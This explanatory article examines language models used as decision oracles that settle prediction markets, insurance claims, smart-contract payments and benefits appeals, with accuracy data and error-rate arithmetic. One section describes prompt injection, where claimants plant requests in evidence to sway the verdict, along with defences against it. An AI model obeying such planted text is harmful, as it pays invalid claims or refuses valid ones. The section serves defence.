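# Generative AI models as decision oracles in automated systems: reliability, accountability and verification

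## What a decision oracle is and where AI models now serve as one

A decision oracle is an outside source of judgement that an automated system queries and whose answer it acts on. The system may be a program that holds the stakes of a bet, a payment service that releases money when a job is complete, or a test suite that blocks a faulty software release. It queries the oracle when its own rules and data do not determine what to do next. People have long made these judgements as referees, claims handlers, testers and arbitrators. In the past few years, developers have begun to use large language models instead. These are general-purpose AI systems, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, that respond to text with text.

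The *caller* is the program that sends the model a question and acts on the answer. A *case* is one matter that needs a decision, together with its facts. The *criterion* is the written rule the model has to apply, and the *evidence* is the documents, search results or data sent to the model with the case. The *verdict* is the model's answer in the form the caller acts on, such as yes or no, a score or a chosen option. The *provider* is the company that makes the model and offers access to it, while the *deployer* is the organisation that uses the model in its own decision process. The *affected person* is the person whose rights, money or opportunities the verdict changes.

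Computer scientists use "oracle" more loosely. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026), a formal design for AI agents, applies the term "oracle consultations" to language model outputs, random numbers, clock times and the decisions of human counsellors who work through a queue, because the program cannot derive any of them from its own state. In the formal model, the responses form a single sequence, and each consultation uses up the next item. The item's source and quality make no difference to the program, so a developer can easily replace the counsellor with a model and leave the rest of the system unchanged.

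### Two older kinds of oracle

The term "oracle" came to this subject from two sources. One is the blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in agreement without a central operator. A smart contract is a program that runs on such a ledger. It can move money by itself, but it can read only data already on the ledger, so another system must supply information such as share prices, football results and flight delays. Mike Hearn used the term this way for Bitcoin as early as 2011, writing that since its nodes cannot measure conditions in the world, "we must rely on an 'oracle'".

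*Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (Caldarelli, 2025) traces what developers tried next. The first oracles were single trusted sources, so one failure or bribe could corrupt the result. A service named Oraclize added a cryptographic proof that data had arrived unaltered from its source, but this didn't show that the source was right. Orisi spread the work over several reporters, but reporters can collude, and one person can pose as several anonymous reporters. Truthcoin, which dates from 2014, was meant to make lying unprofitable and was still in development when Caldarelli wrote. All these attempts face the *blockchain oracle problem*. A ledger can prevent anyone from changing data after it is entered, but can't ensure that the data was true to begin with. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an oracle that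 can establish that a report of rain in New York came from a particular weather site, but not that it rained.

Caldarelli concludes that AI can filter and cross-check what goes into a smart contract but cannot remove the need to trust it, since a model also depends on inputs it cannot verify. This seems right about facts, but callers now also ask models for judgements. An oracle can fetch a share price because the answer already exists somewhere. If a contract depends on whether an organiser cancelled a concert *because of* the weather, there may be no website with the answer, and the oracle has to make a judgement, which could be bad even if all its sources were authentic.

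The second precursor is the *test oracle* from software testing, which is whatever determines whether a program's output for a given input is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. The function correctly returns "false" for 1900, because years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400, but the tester has to know this rule to judge the output. For most real programs, nobody knows the right output in advance, and working it out by hand takes a lot of work. Testers call this the oracle problem, which is also the name of a separate problem with blockchains.

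Testers have long relied on partial substitutes. One is the assertion, a condition that holds for every correct output. For the leap-year function, a tester could assert that 4 divides every year the function accepts. In metamorphic testing, the tester runs one program on two related inputs and checks that the results fit together. In differential testing, the tester gives the same input to two programs that should agree. A language model can write the oracle, for example by turning a function's documentation into assertions, or it can be the oracle and judge the output directly. Both uses are now common, according to Mughal and Bilal's review of 83 studies. Only a model that judges outputs directly is a decision oracle as defined above. Once a model has written an assertion, ordinary code computes every later pass or fail, and a programmer can inspect the assertion before using it.

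Their review also separates how an oracle reaches a verdict from the authority one would cite to defend it. That authority may be a written specification, an older version of the program, a person's instructions, or only what the model learned in training. Just over half of the reviewed studies reach a verdict with no specification at all. This lets the oracle work on undocumented code but leaves little to appeal to when somebody disputes the result. The review ranks these sources by conceptual argument and does not measure error rates by source, but the point also applies to bets and insurance claims. If a verdict misapplies a written criterion, others can demonstrate the error, but without a criterion they can only offer a different opinion.

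### One call from start to finish

Suppose an insurer covers organisers of open-air concerts. The policy pays €20,000 if a public authority orders a concert cancelled because of dangerous weather. It does not cover cancellations caused by weak ticket sales or sick performers. An organiser files a claim for a concert scheduled for 14 June.

The caller is the insurer's claims program. It opens a case with the policy number, the date, the place and the sum, then collects the city's order, the organiser's public announcement and the wind readings for that day as evidence. It combines the policy wording, the facts of the case and the question into a single block of text, the prompt. *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale* (2026), a study of automated contract execution, describes this as the prevailing method. For every new event, the system sends a general-purpose model the full contract text, the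 particular facts (a shipment's weight, a transaction date) and the query. Because the system is stateless and carries nothing over between calls, the deployer pays for a new interpretation of the contract each time, and an earlier interpretation of a clause does not bind a later one. The study proposes instead translating the contract once into a deterministic form, which a symbolic engine then executes.

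The caller also has to specify the form of the answer, because a program cannot act directly on free-form text. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) sets out three forms: a choice among described options, a score on an ordered scale, and a yes-or-no question. In each case the model returns probabilities, for example 0.93 for "yes", and a choice question can include an option to abstain. In the concert case the options might be "pay", "refuse" and "cannot decide". The insurer has decided beforehand what each one triggers: "pay" transfers the money, "refuse" sends a letter, and "cannot decide" passes the file to a claims handler, a step known as *escalation*.

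Suppose the city's order is genuine and went out at nine in the morning, but the organiser had already called off the concert the evening before because hardly anyone had bought tickets. No payment is due, but the only sign of this is the time on the announcement. If the model returns "pay", it makes a *false acceptance*, and the insurer loses €20,000. In the opposite error, a *false rejection*, the organiser has a valid claim but receives a refusal. Here the organiser is the affected person and the insurer is the deployer. The provider processed a page or two of text and may never learn that money depended on it.

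Insurance contracts that use language models to judge claims are still mostly a prospect. According to Allen and colleagues, the only fully automated insurance contracts on blockchains today are parametric, which means that they pay when a measurable event occurs. Their example is Fizzy, a flight-delay product that AXA has since discontinued, which relied on arrival times that need no interpretation. They suggest that language models might make possible contracts that weigh a claimant's narrative, a police report or a repair shop's inspection.

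### Advice, forecasts and agents

People also ask chatbots for judgements about their own lives. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLMs as Oracles*, using 68,000 prompts from public datasets and 140,000 from 52 volunteers, including questions about whether to quit a job or leave a partner. However much people rely on the answer, they can still ignore it. The same is true of advice inside a company. Kalshi, an American prediction market, has an internal tool built on Claude that tests the wording of its contracts, The Paypers reports in *Kalshi develops AI agent to test prediction market contracts*. The report describes a tool for drafting contracts, not settling wagers, so the tool gives advice.

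The boundary is less clear when a person has to approve the model's answer before it takes effect. The model is an adviser if an official studies each file and sometimes disagrees, but it is in practice the decision oracle if the official approves everything unread. The organisation chart would look the same in both cases.

A forecast gives the probability that an event will happen, so a forecaster who gave a concert an 80 per cent chance of taking place was not necessarily wrong if it fell through. A verdict states whether the event happened, and payments depend on it. Models can confuse the two. UMA, the protocol whose users settle disputed bets on the market Polymarket, tried out a bot that proposed outcomes, and the bot sometimes in effect supplied a forecast when a verdict was required. Allen and colleagues note that many of its mistakes came from submitting answers before the deadline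 in the question.

An agent is an AI system that selects its own next steps. It might search for a supplier, negotiate a price and place the order. A decision oracle, by contrast, returns one of the answers the caller has allowed for, and the caller determines what happens next. Both can be involved in one transaction, as when an agent is the caller and uses a separate model to judge whether the supplier delivered what it promised.

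### A general-purpose model in place of a purpose-built one

Automated decisions about people are much older than language models. *Consequential decision making and general-purpose AI*, a presentation by Venkatasubramanian on the Colorado legislature's website, describes a typical system from before 2023 that predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years of a first report. Its builders trained it on data they had gathered for that one task. Each input had a meaning in the field, such as how often a parent had attended a mental health check-in over the past year. After two years, anyone with the records could compare the predictions with the number of children who had entered care.

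A deployer using a general-purpose model writes the criterion in ordinary language and does not need training data. Nevada's employment agency, which wants help with appeals over unemployment benefits, is using an existing model instead of training its own, according to Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*. A Google cloud service retrieves passages from the state's unemployment law and from past appeals and gives them to the model. This approach saves money. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) gives figures that put the cost of a bot such as UMA's at about half a cent per settled question. But the training data, which consisted of past cases with known outcomes, also showed how often the system was wrong. A deployer that never collected such cases has no error rate for the model when it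 goes into use.

Vague wording now causes some of the errors that bad data once caused. Gensyn, a company that runs a betting platform where models settle the markets, reports in *Building Delphi* that in its trials "the cheapest way to get a wrong settlement is a vague prompt". It now gives its users templates with slots for definitions, sources and edge cases.

Venkatasubramanian's further claim that general-purpose tools "cannot be evaluated" for a specific task, or reproducibly, is too strong if taken literally. Anyone can assemble a few hundred cases with known answers and score a model on them, as Chainlink Labs did with questions from Polymarket, and his own conclusion allows such systems for consequential decisions if somebody has evaluated them for the task. His comparison of 137 parameters in COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants, with 175 billion in GPT-3 is also uneven,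 because his COMPAS example is a question about the defendant's postcode, which is an input, whereas the GPT-3 figure counts internal weights. He is right, however, that evaluation no longer comes with the system and has become a separate job that the deployer can skip.

The provider also did not design the model for the deployer's use, and may be unable to tell what that use is. Allen and colleagues imagine a smart contract that offers a reward for vandalising the Washington Monument. To claim it, the vandal commits in advance to a secret detail of the crime, such as a red balloon, and the contract later queries a language model to check whether news reports of the vandalism mention one. The query is harmless by itself, so a provider's safety filter would have little reason to refuse it unless the request included the contract's code. A provider has the same partial view when a model is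 used to decide an insurance claim or a benefits appeal.

The two kinds of decider are not completely distinct. *Narrow Decision Models* describes a model that was trained specifically to make decisions but still accepts instructions and options in natural language. A caller could switch between such a model and a general-purpose one without changing the form of its questions.

### Current uses

Prediction markets are a natural first use for decision oracles, since every bet needs an outcome. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) counts 435,672 markets that settled on Polymarket between January 2021 and mid-March 2026, with $54.4 billion wagered. People proposed the outcomes of those markets and resolved the disputes. On Gensyn's platform, Delphi, a model decides the outcome. Delphi opened on 22 April 2026, the day The Block published *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches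 Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026). Whoever creates a market on Delphi chooses the model from a list and writes the prompt that will settle it. The creator also keeps a position in the market and, The Block reports, earns 1.5 per cent of the trading volume once it settles. The creator therefore has a financial interest in which outcome the model chooses, or at least in the market settling.

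Payments under smart contracts are at an earlier stage. Rally, a marketing service, pays people for social media posts that meet a brand's written rules on things like hashtags, tone and originality. VentureBeat's *GenLayer launches a new method to incentivize people to market your brand* reported its trial release in June 2025. Several models must agree before a payment is made, according to The Defiant's *GPT, Claude, and Gemini Are KOL Campaign Trust Layer*, a syndicated and rather promotional article. GenLayer, the network Rally runs on, is also behind Internet Court, a standard for disputes between AI agents over money in escrow. A consortium of 27 companies launched it on 10 July 2026, according to The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026), which discloses a business link to one of the parties. It is hard to tell how much of this is in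 regular use. An undated podcast page, Unchained's *How GenLayer Is Building a Court System for Disputes Between AI Agents*, describes GenLayer as not yet live.

Chainlink, whose oracle network supplies prices to many smart contracts, also offers to connect those contracts to language models. In its post *The Intersection Between AI Models and Oracles*, the company suggests using a single model where it is "deemed reliable enough to control value" and combining several where one might hallucinate (invent an answer). The post does not specify who should judge a model's reliability or on what evidence.

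Outside the crypto industry, a person usually makes the final decision. Cleary Gottlieb's *2026 Int’l Arbitration Trends* mentions the American Arbitration Association's new "AI Arbitrator", which drafts awards that a human arbitrator must approve. In an account published by NASCIO (2025), the association of state technology chiefs, Nevada says its unemployment appeals referees "retain complete decision-making authority" over an AI tool's recommendations, and credits the tool with cutting response times by up to 75 per cent. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* confirms that a person must verify the output. But six months after Nevada's account was published, AP (2026) reported that the agency was still rolling out the tool, at a total price of $2.6 million, after disappointing accuracy had caused delays. The 75 per cent figure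 therefore predates the rollout and cannot describe appeals in normal operation.

Utah is trying to remove the physician's signature from prescription renewals in stages. On 6 January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which a Doctronic system renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls it the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) describes the technology as based on a large language model but does not identify whose model it is. The pilot covers 192 drugs, and physicians check the output for the first 250 patients (*Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026). After five months the pilot was still in that first phase. The system had recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases,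 and the physicians had agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations (Fierce Healthcare, *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). The sample was small and the physicians were Doctronic's own, so the state's independent review will be stronger evidence than this first result.

The systems in the table that act without a human signature are mostly ones where both sides chose the arrangement and only money is at stake. An unemployed worker in Nevada, by contrast, did not choose the tool that prepares the ruling in their case.

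| Question for the model | Earlier decider | Automatic consequence | Human signature | Known scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which outcome of a Delphi market came true? | Committees, token holders or the platform's operator | The market settles and winning shares pay out | No | Open since 22 April 2026 |
| Does a post satisfy a campaign's rules? (Rally) | The brand's marketing staff | The smart contract pays the post's author | No | Trial release, June 2025 |
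| Which AI agent is right about an escrow payment? (Internet Court) | Courts or human arbitrators | The verdict determines who receives the money | No | 27 companies at launch, July 2026 |
| Is a program's output correct? | A tester, or checks that a programmer wrote | The test passes or fails | Varies by team | Now common, per Mughal and Bilal |
| Who should win an arbitration? (AI Arbitrator) | A human arbitrator | The system produces a draft award | Yes | Not known |
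| Should an unemployment appeal succeed? (Nevada) | An appeals referee | The system produces a recommendation | Yes | $2.6 million project, per AP |
| Should a patient's prescription continue? (Utah) | A doctor | The system recommends renewal or escalates | Yes, in the first phase | 192 drugs; doctors check the first 250 patients |

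## How the question and the evidence reach the model

Before a model decides anything, somebody has to write the criterion, fix its dates and definitions, find the evidence, specify the form of the answer and decide what the model may do when it can't determine the answer. A better model often can't correct a mistake made at this stage. For example, if the insurer's claims program never collects the concert organiser's announcement, no model can establish that the announcement came the evening before the city's order.

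### What makes a verdict count as correct

Mughal and Bilal use *source of authority* to mean what one would cite to defend a verdict. They distinguish it from the oracle's form, such as an assertion or an expected value, and from its mechanism, the way the system computes a pass or fail. "LLM as a judge", the usual name for having a model assess outputs directly, describes only the mechanism. One such judge may apply a written requirement while another applies only what it learned in training.

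Their review sorts its 83 studies by seven sources of authority. The examples here use the leap-year function, tested on the year 1900.

| Source of authority | What one would point to | Studies that mainly rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| A written specification | Documentation that states the leap-year rule | 35 |
| The existing code and its tests | What the function returns now | 17 |
| The model's own knowledge | Whatever the model learned about leap years | 17 |
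| Criteria a person supplies for the occasion | A tester's instructions for this run | 7 |
| A separate implementation | The answer from another calendar program | 5 |
| An earlier version | What the previous release returned | 2 |
| Failures that need no rule | A crash | 0 |

If the oracle treats the existing code as the standard for correct behavior, it approves whatever the program does now, including its bugs. A model that relies on its own knowledge can be wrong without giving any sign of it.

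A prompt doesn't always supply a specification. Mughal and Bilal treat "decide whether this output is correct" as only a task instruction, because it doesn't describe correct behaviour. By the same reasoning, an insurer that asks a model "Is this claim valid?" without providing the policy gets an answer based on the model's own criteria. Pasting the policy into the prompt or having the model retrieve it from a file would each supply the specification.

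### The Zelensky suit market

A written criterion can still fail to settle a case. On 22 May 2025 Polymarket opened a market on whether Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, would wear a suit before July. Struct's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July* reproduces the rule, which did not define a suit. A "Yes" required an authentic photograph or video of Zelensky "wearing a suit", taken and released by 30 June, and the source was to be "a consensus of credible reporting".

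On 24 June Zelensky attended a NATO event in a black jacket and trousers. They appeared to be of the same fabric but were less traditional in shape than classic Western tailoring, according to Protos' *Polymarket suitgate*, which also quotes a BBC update: "Zelenskyy swaps military fatigues for black suit at Nato summit". Some bettors objected that the outfit lacked a tie or a matching set, according to Wen, Zhou and Huang's *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026). Everybody had seen the pictures, but 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit* reported that more than $160 million depended on the definition of "suit". UMA's token holders eventually voted "No", and the market closed on 8 July with total volume of $242 million, according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*.

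Any decider, human or model, would first have had to choose an authority, and several were available:

- The ordinary meaning of "suit" gave no clear answer, since people looking at the same photographs disagreed.
- Press usage favoured "Yes", and the rule itself named the press as its source. But it didn't specify how many outlets make a consensus, or whether a headline writer's choice of noun counts as reporting on the question.
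- Precedent favoured "No". UMA had decided in May that a similar outfit was not a suit, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*.

Even the background to the bet was ambiguous. In February, Zelensky had told a reporter that he would wear a "костюм" after the war. Polymarket Guide's *Market Overview* points out that the Ukrainian word can mean a uniform or a coordinated outfit as well as a suit.

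A model could write a fluent defence of either outcome. A more capable model might write a better one, but it couldn't find a definition that nobody had written. If the rule names an authority, a model can apply it in the same way to every case. The rule could have counted any matching jacket and trousers as a suit, with or without a tie, or it could have required three of five listed news outlets to call the outfit a suit. Either version would have left far less to argue about. A later market was on whether Zelensky would wear "a suit and tie" at his next meeting with Donald Trump. A tie is easier to identify than a suit, but according to Orrery's *Zelenskyy wears a suit and tie during next Trump meeting?*, the rule again relied on a consensus of credible reporting.

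Tighter definitions can cause bettors to lose over a detail of the wording even when they foresaw the event correctly, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes. Loose definitions can let a market settle as "Yes" when it is disputable whether the event happened. Tim Craig, writing for DL News, recalls a $7 million market on a mineral deal between Ukraine and the United States that settled as "Yes" although the two countries had no official agreement.

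Wen and colleagues tested whether models can spot such rules in advance. They gave four models the rules and timestamps of 1,098 Polymarket markets, half of which had ended in a dispute, and asked which ones had. The best model was right 57 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Wen and colleagues infer that disputes come mainly from events and that wording plays little part. That inference is too strong, because the models may have missed defects in the wording, but the suit market partly supports it. Its rule would have worked if Zelensky had worn only fatigues, or a pinstriped suit and a tie, and it failed only when he wore something in between.

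### Fixing the dates

A deadline needs the same care, because an event, its disclosure and its appearance in an official source can fall on different days. Mwenda (2026) reports a dispute over an $80 million market on whether the company MicroStrategy would sell bitcoin by 31 May. It sold before the deadline, but its regulatory filing came out later, and the market settled as "No". Traders argued that the sale date on the blockchain should have counted. The suit rule had addressed this problem by requiring that the images be both taken and released in time.

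Early figures may also change. NASCAR race results appear at once but remain subject to protests and penalties, and Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* notes that a market's rules may not distinguish preliminary results from final ones. Waiting for the official result solves this, but the wait can be indefinite. In Polymarket Guide's *Potential Solutions*, one user suggests a clause that accepts preliminary results if no official ones appear within, say, 24 hours.

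Timing is also the most common reason for disputes among human deciders. *UMA's AI Experiment* (UMA, 2025) reports that more than 80 per cent of disputes on UMA's system concern answers proposed too early. Models also have trouble with timing, and they introduce further errors about when a text was written.

### Chainlink's trial

Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* (2025) describes a system with three modules. The Question Transformer rewrites a market's question with explicit dates and conditions to make searches more precise. The Information Gathering module searches the web through services such as Perplexity or Google's Gemini, then downloads the full text of the pages they cite instead of relying on excerpts. The Fact Extraction module has the model reason through those pages in writing and name the outcome. The system stores the reasoning so that people can audit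 it.

Chainlink ran the system with OpenAI's GPT-4o on 1,660 outcomes from Polymarket markets that had each traded more than $100,000, and counted an answer as right only if it exactly matched the recorded outcome. The system got 89.3 per cent right, leaving nearly 180 wrong. It scored 99.7 per cent on sports, 85.0 per cent on cryptocurrency and 84.3 per cent on politics. Unlike a football match, a price threshold or a political development often has neither a known end time nor an official result.

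Many of the errors concerned time. The system struggled to determine whether Elon Musk had tweeted about Dogecoin more than three times in March, which requires a complete set of posts and a count, and whether an interest rate rise came before or after a GDP report. News articles rarely include such details because few readers want them. Chainlink found that rewriting questions with explicit dates consistently improved accuracy, but did not report by how much.

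This is a vendor's test of its own system, using a model that OpenAI has since replaced. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Tarun Kota's Yale thesis, identifies two further problems that would raise the score: Chainlink did not exclude events that GPT-4o might have remembered from training, and heavily traded markets get more press coverage than most, which makes their outcomes easier to find.

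Newer figures vary with the questions. In Kota's own test, on 1,189 questions from Kalshi that closed too late for the models to have memorised the outcomes, single models scored between 81 and 82 per cent. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), of the forecasting company FutureSearch, report a much better result in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. They used three agents built on Gemini 3 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.5 for questions on which the agents disagreed. An expert checked a random 100 of the 1,499 verdicts and found four errors, from which the researchers estimate an accuracy of about 95 per cent and an error rate between 1.6 and 9.8 per cent. Their system had also written the questions and discarded any that it did not rate as certain to be resolvable, whereas a deployer who receives questions from customers has no such filter.

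None of these tests repeats Chainlink's. Wen and colleagues compared several models on the same 259 disputed Polymarket markets. GPT-4o matched UMA's final outcome in 78 per cent of them and DeepSeek V3.1 in 90 per cent. Newer models seem to help, even on contested cases, though matching UMA is not the same as being right. On the suit market, for example, a model would have had to answer "No" to match UMA.

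### Finding the evidence

Kota's system searches for each question with a fixed phrase and collects up to ten sources. It gives every model the same package, which contains the question and each source's title, address, date and most relevant passages. A date filter removes anything published more than a day after the market's resolution date. The system stores the package, so a second run starts from the same evidence, and anyone examining an error can tell whether the search or the model caused it.

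The search caused some of the wrong answers. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* in its 51st season. He did, but all ten sources were lists of hosts or other articles that did not mention him, and all three models answered "No". Another was whether the S&P 500, an index of American share prices, would pass 6,699.99 before January 2026. It did, but the search returned only forecasts from 2023 and 2024, which the date filter let through because it excluded only pages that were too new. The models correctly reasoned that a forecast does not show that something happened, but then concluded that it had not happened.

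Finding no reports of an event suggests that it did not happen if it would have been widely covered. Bosse and colleagues give the example of a US attack on Greenland, which everybody would have heard about. The same inference fails for obscure events. Their Gemini agents wrongly answered a question about whether the US Treasury had added at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list, because they took a lack of search results as proof that it had not. The answer was in a database, and in the researchers' experience, most current agents struggle with sites that require filling in a form or clicking to load more content, and with finding particular values in long PDF files.

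A page can also change after the period in question. One question was whether the US Department of Transportation would list certain road safety grants on its website between mid-October and the end of December 2025. Gemini 3 Pro read the current page, found a "last updated" date within the period and gave a verdict. Opus 4.5 fetched archived copies from the right weeks under one prompt and concluded under another that it could not verify the answer.

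A program can skip the web search when the facts exist as structured data. UMA's experimental bot first classifies the question. For sports results and asset prices, it writes code that queries a data service directly, and it was right 99.3 per cent of the time on such markets. It was right 72 per cent of the time on questions about how often a politician would use a particular phrase at a rally, even excluding markets that settled as "too early". Those questions require the bot to find the right video, get a usable transcript and count the uses of the phrase.

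### Evidence from people with a stake in the verdict

The evidence often comes from somebody who wants a particular verdict. The concert organiser wrote both the claim and the public announcement, and a seller in an escrow dispute describes their own delivery. Claims handlers and judges have always had to allow for this, but a language model may also obey a request, written into the evidence, to return a certain verdict. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. It is possible because the caller's instructions and the claimant's documents reach the model as one run of text. Any material that an outsider can write or edit can carry such a request, including uploaded files and public web pages.

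Evidence can be false even if nobody meant it to influence a particular case. Polymarket shows its users AI-written summaries of the news about a market. Columbia Journalism Review's *Polymarket's AI Is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* found that these summaries cite the news-pravda.com network more than a thousand times. Dozens of the links are labelled with the names of other outlets, such as Reuters. In one case, a site in the network presented as certain what the Financial Times had reported cautiously, and the summary repeated the distortion and credited it to the Financial Times. The summaries inform bettors and do not settle markets, but a decision oracle that searches the open web could retrieve the same pages.

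One defence is to fix the sources in advance. Kalshi now settles some weather markets on data from The Weather Company (Gil, 2026, *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*). A claimant can't easily plant text in such a feed, and both sides know beforehand what will count. But a fixed list doesn't help with questions its sources don't cover. Chainlink also doubts that any fixed list will stay reliable for long and wants a system that ranks sources as it runs. Such a ranking would adapt better, but it adds another judgement that somebody could influence or dispute.

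A second defence is to keep instructions separate from data. The caller can mark the evidence as quoted material and tell the model not to follow any instructions inside it. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the model still processes the quoted material as language. A safer method is to have ordinary code extract the few facts the criterion needs, such as a date and a wind speed, and pass only those to the model. This works for a weather reading but hardly at all for a witness statement. Restricting the model to a few permitted answers also limits the damage, because planted text then can't make the caller do anything outside that list, though it may still change a "refuse" to a "pay".

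The caller can also require several independent sources, but twenty websites that copy one report amount to one source. A cryptographic proof of origin, like Oraclize's, does not help if an interested party wrote the page. UMA's bot compares its answers with the market's own prices to catch made-up answers. Bettors set those prices, so the check gives some weight to people with money at stake. Allen and colleagues regard the behaviour of these systems under real attacks as an open research question.

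### Reasons and a fixed format

The caller usually asks for reasons along with the verdict. In Kota's test, each model had to use a machine-readable template to return "YES" or "NO", a confidence score between 0 and 1, and an explanation. If a reply failed, the system tried again, up to three attempts in all. The template and retries help ensure that the caller can process the answer, but the answer may still be wrong.

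The explanation mainly helps whoever checks the verdict. One market concerned whether "Star" would appear on a Taylor Swift album, and its rules specified that this meant the word in the lyrics. One model looked for a performer named Star and answered "NO" with a confidence of 0.75. Nobody could have told from the verdict and score alone that it had answered a different question. The other two models read the question correctly and also answered "NO", although the evidence included articles about the album's lyrics. A model can therefore misread either the criterion or the evidence, and a deployer needs the explanation to know which problem to fix.

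### When the model cannot tell

Another of Kota's questions was whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. The sources implied cuts of about $825 billion but did not confirm that any bill had become law. All three models answered "NO", and the recorded outcome was "YES". Kota's thesis attributes this to a bias that the models share. But the criterion required a law, so the best answer from this evidence was that they could not tell, which the template let them express only through a low confidence score. The same is true of the question about the S&P 500.

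A model may not annul a question even when it has the option. Bosse and colleagues' system allowed annulment, but the three Gemini agents on their own would have annulled none of the 1,499 questions. All five annulments came from Opus 4.5. An expert who checked 100 of the questions thought that three should have been annulled, and the system had annulled one of them. The data needed to answer those three questions did not exist, in one case because a US government shutdown had stopped its collection. According to Bosse and colleagues, the Gemini agents tended not to annul questions because they accepted search excerpts without checking whether the rules allowed the source.

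A model can also abstain too readily. UMA's bot could answer "Yes", "No", "50:50" or "too early". It was right on 78 per cent of more than 3,000 markets, and on 95 per cent once UMA left out those that settled as "50:50" or "too early". UMA attributes the gap to caution, since it designed the bot to avoid claims it could not fully defend. This is hard to reconcile with Allen and colleagues' account, in which the bot often answered before the deadline. The two accounts imply opposite fixes, which are to make the bot answer more readily or to make it wait.

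The reason for abstaining also determines what the caller should do next. If the deadline has not passed, the caller can ask again later. If evidence is missing, it can search elsewhere or request a document. If the criterion is unclear, as in the suit market, neither waiting nor more evidence will help, and the question has to go to someone with the authority to interpret the rule. A single "cannot decide" option does not distinguish these cases, so the template should ask the model why it is abstaining.

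## How often the verdict is wrong, and how to measure it

To measure how often an oracle is wrong, evaluators run it on cases with known answers, called *reference verdicts*, and compare the results. A reference verdict can come from the facts, such as the result of a football match, from a formal check, or from people who decide the same case. *Accuracy* is the share of the oracle's verdicts that match the reference verdicts. It counts every error equally, although false acceptances and false rejections harm different people.

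Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, recommend two separate error rates for a model that returns yes-or-no verdicts. The *false-acceptance rate* is the share of invalid cases the model approves, and the *false-rejection rate* is the share of valid cases it refuses. Each rate has its own denominator, so accuracy alone is not enough to calculate either.

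### An early result from Blocksworld

Blocksworld is a standard AI planning puzzle in which the planner must find a series of moves that turns one arrangement of blocks into another. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) had GPT-4 write plans for 100 of these problems and judge whether each plan was valid. When it judged a plan invalid, it tried again with its criticism in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. The reference verdicts came from VAL, a conventional program that checks plans against the puzzle's rules.

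GPT-4 judged 61 of the 100 final plans correctly. A program that approved every plan would have judged 55 correctly. GPT-4 rejected only 1 of the 55 valid plans, but it accepted 38 of the 45 invalid ones, a false-acceptance rate of 84 per cent. Of the 92 plans it approved, 38 would not have worked.

GPT-4's false-acceptance rate on all the plans it saw was probably much lower than 84 per cent. The process stopped as soon as GPT-4 approved a plan, and the figure excludes invalid plans that it caught earlier and sent back for revision. Problems took 3.48 rounds on average, so GPT-4 had rejected about 250 earlier plans, many of them presumably invalid. The better evidence against GPT-4 as a judge is that 88 final plans were valid when VAL did the checking, compared with 55 when GPT-4 did. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but the same arithmetic applies to its successors.

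### How the share of invalid claims changes the picture

Suppose the insurer receives 10,000 claims in a year, of which 500 are invalid. Its model has a false-acceptance rate of 20 per cent and a false-rejection rate of 2 per cent.

| | Model approves | Model refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid claims | 9,310 | 190 | 9,500 |
| Invalid claims | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 9,410 | 590 | 10,000 |

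The model is right about 9,710 of the 10,000 claims, so its accuracy is 97.1 per cent. Approving every claim unread would have been 95 per cent accurate. But 190 of the model's 590 refusals, or 32 per cent, are of valid claims. The model refuses only 2 per cent of valid claims, but these outnumber invalid ones by 19 to 1.

If 2,000 of the claims were invalid and the two error rates stayed the same, accuracy would fall to 94.4 per cent, but only 9 per cent of refusals would be wrong because there would be more invalid claims to refuse. A deployer therefore can't rely on another company's accuracy figure, even with the same model and prompt, unless the mix of cases is also the same.

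The insurer doesn't see the rows of this table. It sees only that the model refused 5.9 per cent of claims. If it has measured the two error rates on a test set, it can work back to the true share of invalid claims. Call the true share *p*, the observed share of refusals *q*, the false-acceptance rate *a* and the false-rejection rate *r*. Refusals consist of the invalid claims that the model catches and the valid ones that it wrongly turns down:

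*q* = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*r*

Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (*q* − *r*) / (1 − *a* − *r*)

In this example, the corrected estimate is (0.059 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.02) = 0.039 / 0.78 = 0.05, which matches the true rate of 5 per cent. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

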